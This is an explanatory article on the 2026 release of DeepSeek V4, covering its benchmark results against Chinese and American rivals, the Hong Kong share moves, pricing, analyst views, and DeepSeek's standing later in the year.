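The Information's coding claim was no less believable after the new Qwen model and Kimi K2.5 came out. Neither matched Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on software repair, so a V4 that beat Opus and GPT would also have beaten Qwen and Kimi. Some of the rumours about V4 did become less impressive, because a trillion parameters was no longer unusual for a Chinese model, and a V4 that couldn't read images would lack an ability K2.5 had. A million-token context window would still stand out, since Qwen accepted 256,000 tokens and Moonshot tested K2.5 with a window of the same size.

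The V4 preview scored 3.8 points above K2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, solving about 19 more of its 500 problems. That would have been a clear lead among open models in mid-February, but SemiAnalysis dates Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, to 20 April, four days before V4. K2.6 could coordinate 300 helpers, three times as many as K2.5.

### How markets reacted to V4

The largest price moves on 24 April were in Hong Kong. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, rose about 10%, according to Gordon. Oninvest's *DeepSeek has released a new "competitor to ChatGPT and Claude"* put the rise at 9.4% and reported that Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, gained more than 13%. Harici gave 9% for SMIC and 15% for Hua Hong. The figures may differ because the outlets took prices at different times of day. Investors expected V4 to increase demand for Chinese chips.

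Shares in two of DeepSeek's competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, fell more than 9% each. Zhipu develops the GLM models and trades as Knowledge Atlas. The Hang Seng index rose 0.2% the same day, so the fall was specific to these companies.

The American sell-off that followed R1 did not recur after V4. On Monday 27 April, Baptista described the reaction as subdued, and the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets reached new highs, helped by optimism about AI. That was only one trading day after V4's release, and the sell-off had come a week after R1's. But in August Reuters still described R1 as the model that had gone viral, and wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "regain ground" against its Chinese rivals.

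JPMorgan thought investors had overreacted by selling Zhipu and MiniMax. According to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W, but JPMorgan Argues* (2026), the bank argued that both companies lacked the chips to meet demand. V4 had shown that Huawei's chips could run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so both could hope for a larger and cheaper supply. The bank was already recommending both shares, which gave it a reason to call the fall a mistake, but Zhipu's later performance supports its view. By 22 June, a Wallstreetcn headline put the company's value above HK$1 trillion, following the success of GLM-5.2.

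### Prices and ratings against rivals

V4-Pro was very cheap by American standards but ordinary by Chinese ones. These were the prices per million output tokens in April:

| Seller or model | Price |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30.00 |
| Anthropic | $25.00 |
| Kimi | $4.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.50 |
| V4-Pro | $3.48 |
| V4-Flash | $0.28 |

JPMorgan used the two-cent price difference between GLM-5.1 and V4-Pro to argue that DeepSeek was not forcing other companies' prices down. The argument is convincing for V4-Pro, the flagship, but less so for V4-Flash, which cost less than a tenth as much as GLM-5.1 and could do many of the same jobs.

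DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best closed models. The Next Web found it unusual for a company to publish such an estimate, and thought it showed either honesty or a wish to keep expectations low before outsiders tested the model.

*DeepSeek V4* rates V4-Pro as level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public tests of agents. DeepSeek's announcement made a stronger claim, that V4-Pro was the best open model at agentic coding. K2.6 was only four days old at the time, so DeepSeek must have added it to the comparison very late or seen its scores early.

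Code Arena users preferred the rival models to V4-Pro. They compare two models' responses to the same programming request and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On 24 April, GLM-5.1 was fifth with 1,534 points, Kimi K2.6 sixth with 1,529 and V4-Pro 14th with 1,456. If the scale works as in chess, voters would prefer GLM-5.1 to V4-Pro about 61% of the time. V4-Pro's rating was probably still uncertain on its first day.

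Lian Jye Su of Omdia, who had correctly predicted that DeepSeek's next model would use mHC, said V4 had followed "a rather predictable path". Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors thought investors had already priced in the "wow factor", and that the important question was whether China could keep advancing with its own chips. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research also thought V4's use of Chinese chips was its most significant feature. A week before the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek launched on Huawei's chips first.

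### Why V4 caused less of a shock

Su explained the calm by saying that investors had come to expect strong new competitors and that share prices already reflected this. Newspapers had been reporting on V4 since January, and JPMorgan had listed it as the most threatening competitive event of April and May for Zhipu and MiniMax. But if investors had fully prepared for V4, shares in those two companies would not have lost 9% in a day. Su's explanation therefore fits the calm in US shares better than the moves in Chinese shares.

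Part of the difference is which shares investors could trade. MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong only in January 2026, and by April their shares had risen 370% and 700% from their offer prices. In January 2025, investors betting on the effects of a new DeepSeek model had to trade shares in companies such as Nvidia, but by April 2026 they could sell shares in DeepSeek's direct competitors, whose high prices had plenty of room to fall.

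Competition in China had also become much stronger. The analyst Ivan Su told CNBC that DeepSeek did not have to position itself against other Chinese open models when R1 came out. Rivals such as Kimi k1.5 existed then, but R1 was far enough ahead that few people paid attention to them. DeepSeek's openness has helped them catch up. According to JPMorgan, Qwen, GLM and Kimi all adopted V3's method of routing tokens to experts within about four to six months.

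V4's lead over these Chinese models was smaller than R1's had been, while its distance from the American models had changed less. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and R1 matched it about four months later. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the American models, a range that includes R1's gap. CAISI estimated eight months, so V4 may have been somewhat further behind than R1 was. Artificial Analysis found that V4-Pro improved significantly on DeepSeek's earlier models, but placed it among the leading open models and not clearly above them.

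The long wait contributed to the weaker reaction to V4. Between mid-February and late April, Moonshot released K2.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic replaced models that V4 had roughly matched. But the wait can't fully explain the reaction, because a February version would have had two months less training and probably lower scores.

V4 also gave investors less reason than R1 had to wonder whether AI companies needed so many chips. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, and by that measure V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much as V3's. DeepSeek had also said that it was short of computing power and waiting for more of Huawei's chips. That news gave investors little reason to sell shares in chip companies and some reason to buy SMIC's.

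A smaller lead probably best explains developers' lack of excitement, while lower surprise and the message about chips better explain the calm on Wall Street. Later releases suggest that a Chinese model could still unsettle people after V4, but had to be clearly stronger than the others. The June headline about Zhipu described GLM-5.2 as a possible "DeepSeek 2.0 moment". In July, *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending, though analysts still expected demand for computing to rise.

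### DeepSeek's position in late 2026

The official versions of V4 improved DeepSeek's position over the summer without putting it back in first place. In August, Artificial Analysis gave these scores to open models:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 |
| V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 51 |
| V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 50 |

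Qwen3.8-27B can run on a consumer's own machine, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The larger Qwen3.8-Max also has open weights, whereas in January Alibaba kept its best model closed. SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group, ranked Qwen3.8-Max first among 12 Chinese models in July and K3 second, ifeng (2026) reported. V4-Flash came fourth and V4-Pro fifth, though V4-Flash scored highest in mathematics.

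DeepSeek's advantage was cost. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4-Flash-0731 scored 50 in Artificial Analysis' tests and cost about $0.03 per task on average. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same score but cost $0.50 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 and cost $0.05 per task, after an 80% price cut the day before DeepSeek's release.

V4.1-Flash, released in September, challenged K3 more directly. DeepSeek said it beat K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on tests including Terminal-Bench 3.0 and DeepSWE, and beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Opus 5 was 13 points ahead of it on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that DeepSeek described the October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, as stronger, faster and less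 wordy.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, judged on 20 October that the updated model dominated DeepSWE on performance for its price. But the highest-scoring open model on Artificial Analysis' ranking that day was MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi, whose Hunter Alpha model people had mistaken for V4 in March. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 24 October. DeepSeek had no new flagship to compete with these because it had released V4.1 only in the smaller Flash size.

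By late 2026, DeepSeek was one of perhaps five leading Chinese developers and had a strong claim to be the best value among them. The best American models were still ahead on the hardest agent tasks, and American companies' commercial lead was much wider. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion in August, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, an American order restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

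DeepSeek had begun competing more actively for users. In May, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that the company made no special effort to win users during the R1 boom, and compared that traffic to small sesame seeds. In October, DeepSeek set up a product department. By 4 November, DeepSeek Harness, its software for running agents, had 1.54 million daily users by the company's own count. The company was also no longer short of money. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported on 5 November, in an article about its second funding round, that it had raised 105.5 billion yuan, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors.
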